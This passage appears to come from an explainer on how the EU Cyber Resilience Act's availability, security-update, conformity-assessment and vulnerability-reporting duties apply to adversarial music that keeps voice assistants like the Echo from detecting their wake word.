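From that second date, new products must protect the availability of their essential and basic functions, including through measures against denial-of-service attacks. What this requires depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. The law doesn't mention sound and was probably written with network attacks in mind, but music that keeps an assistant from responding fits the ordinary meaning of denial of service, so a careful manufacturer would include it in the assessment. No court or regulator appears to have decided the question.

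The Act also requires security updates, automatic by default where appropriate, and a support period of at least five years unless the product is expected to be used for less time. Wake-word detectors are updated slowly, and these rules could help if manufacturers treat a weakness to crafted sound as a vulnerability. Makers of virtual assistants need an outside assessor unless they follow recognised European standards or certification schemes, in which case they can assess their own products.

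A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These duties also cover products sold before December 2027.

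A demonstration by researchers on their own Echo wouldn't trigger mandatory reporting, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. Such evidence would be hard to get for adversarial music, because an Echo sends nothing to Amazon when it misses its wake word, and the owner may assume the device is faulty. A log of failed self-tests, shared with the owner's permission, would give the manufacturer something to investigate.
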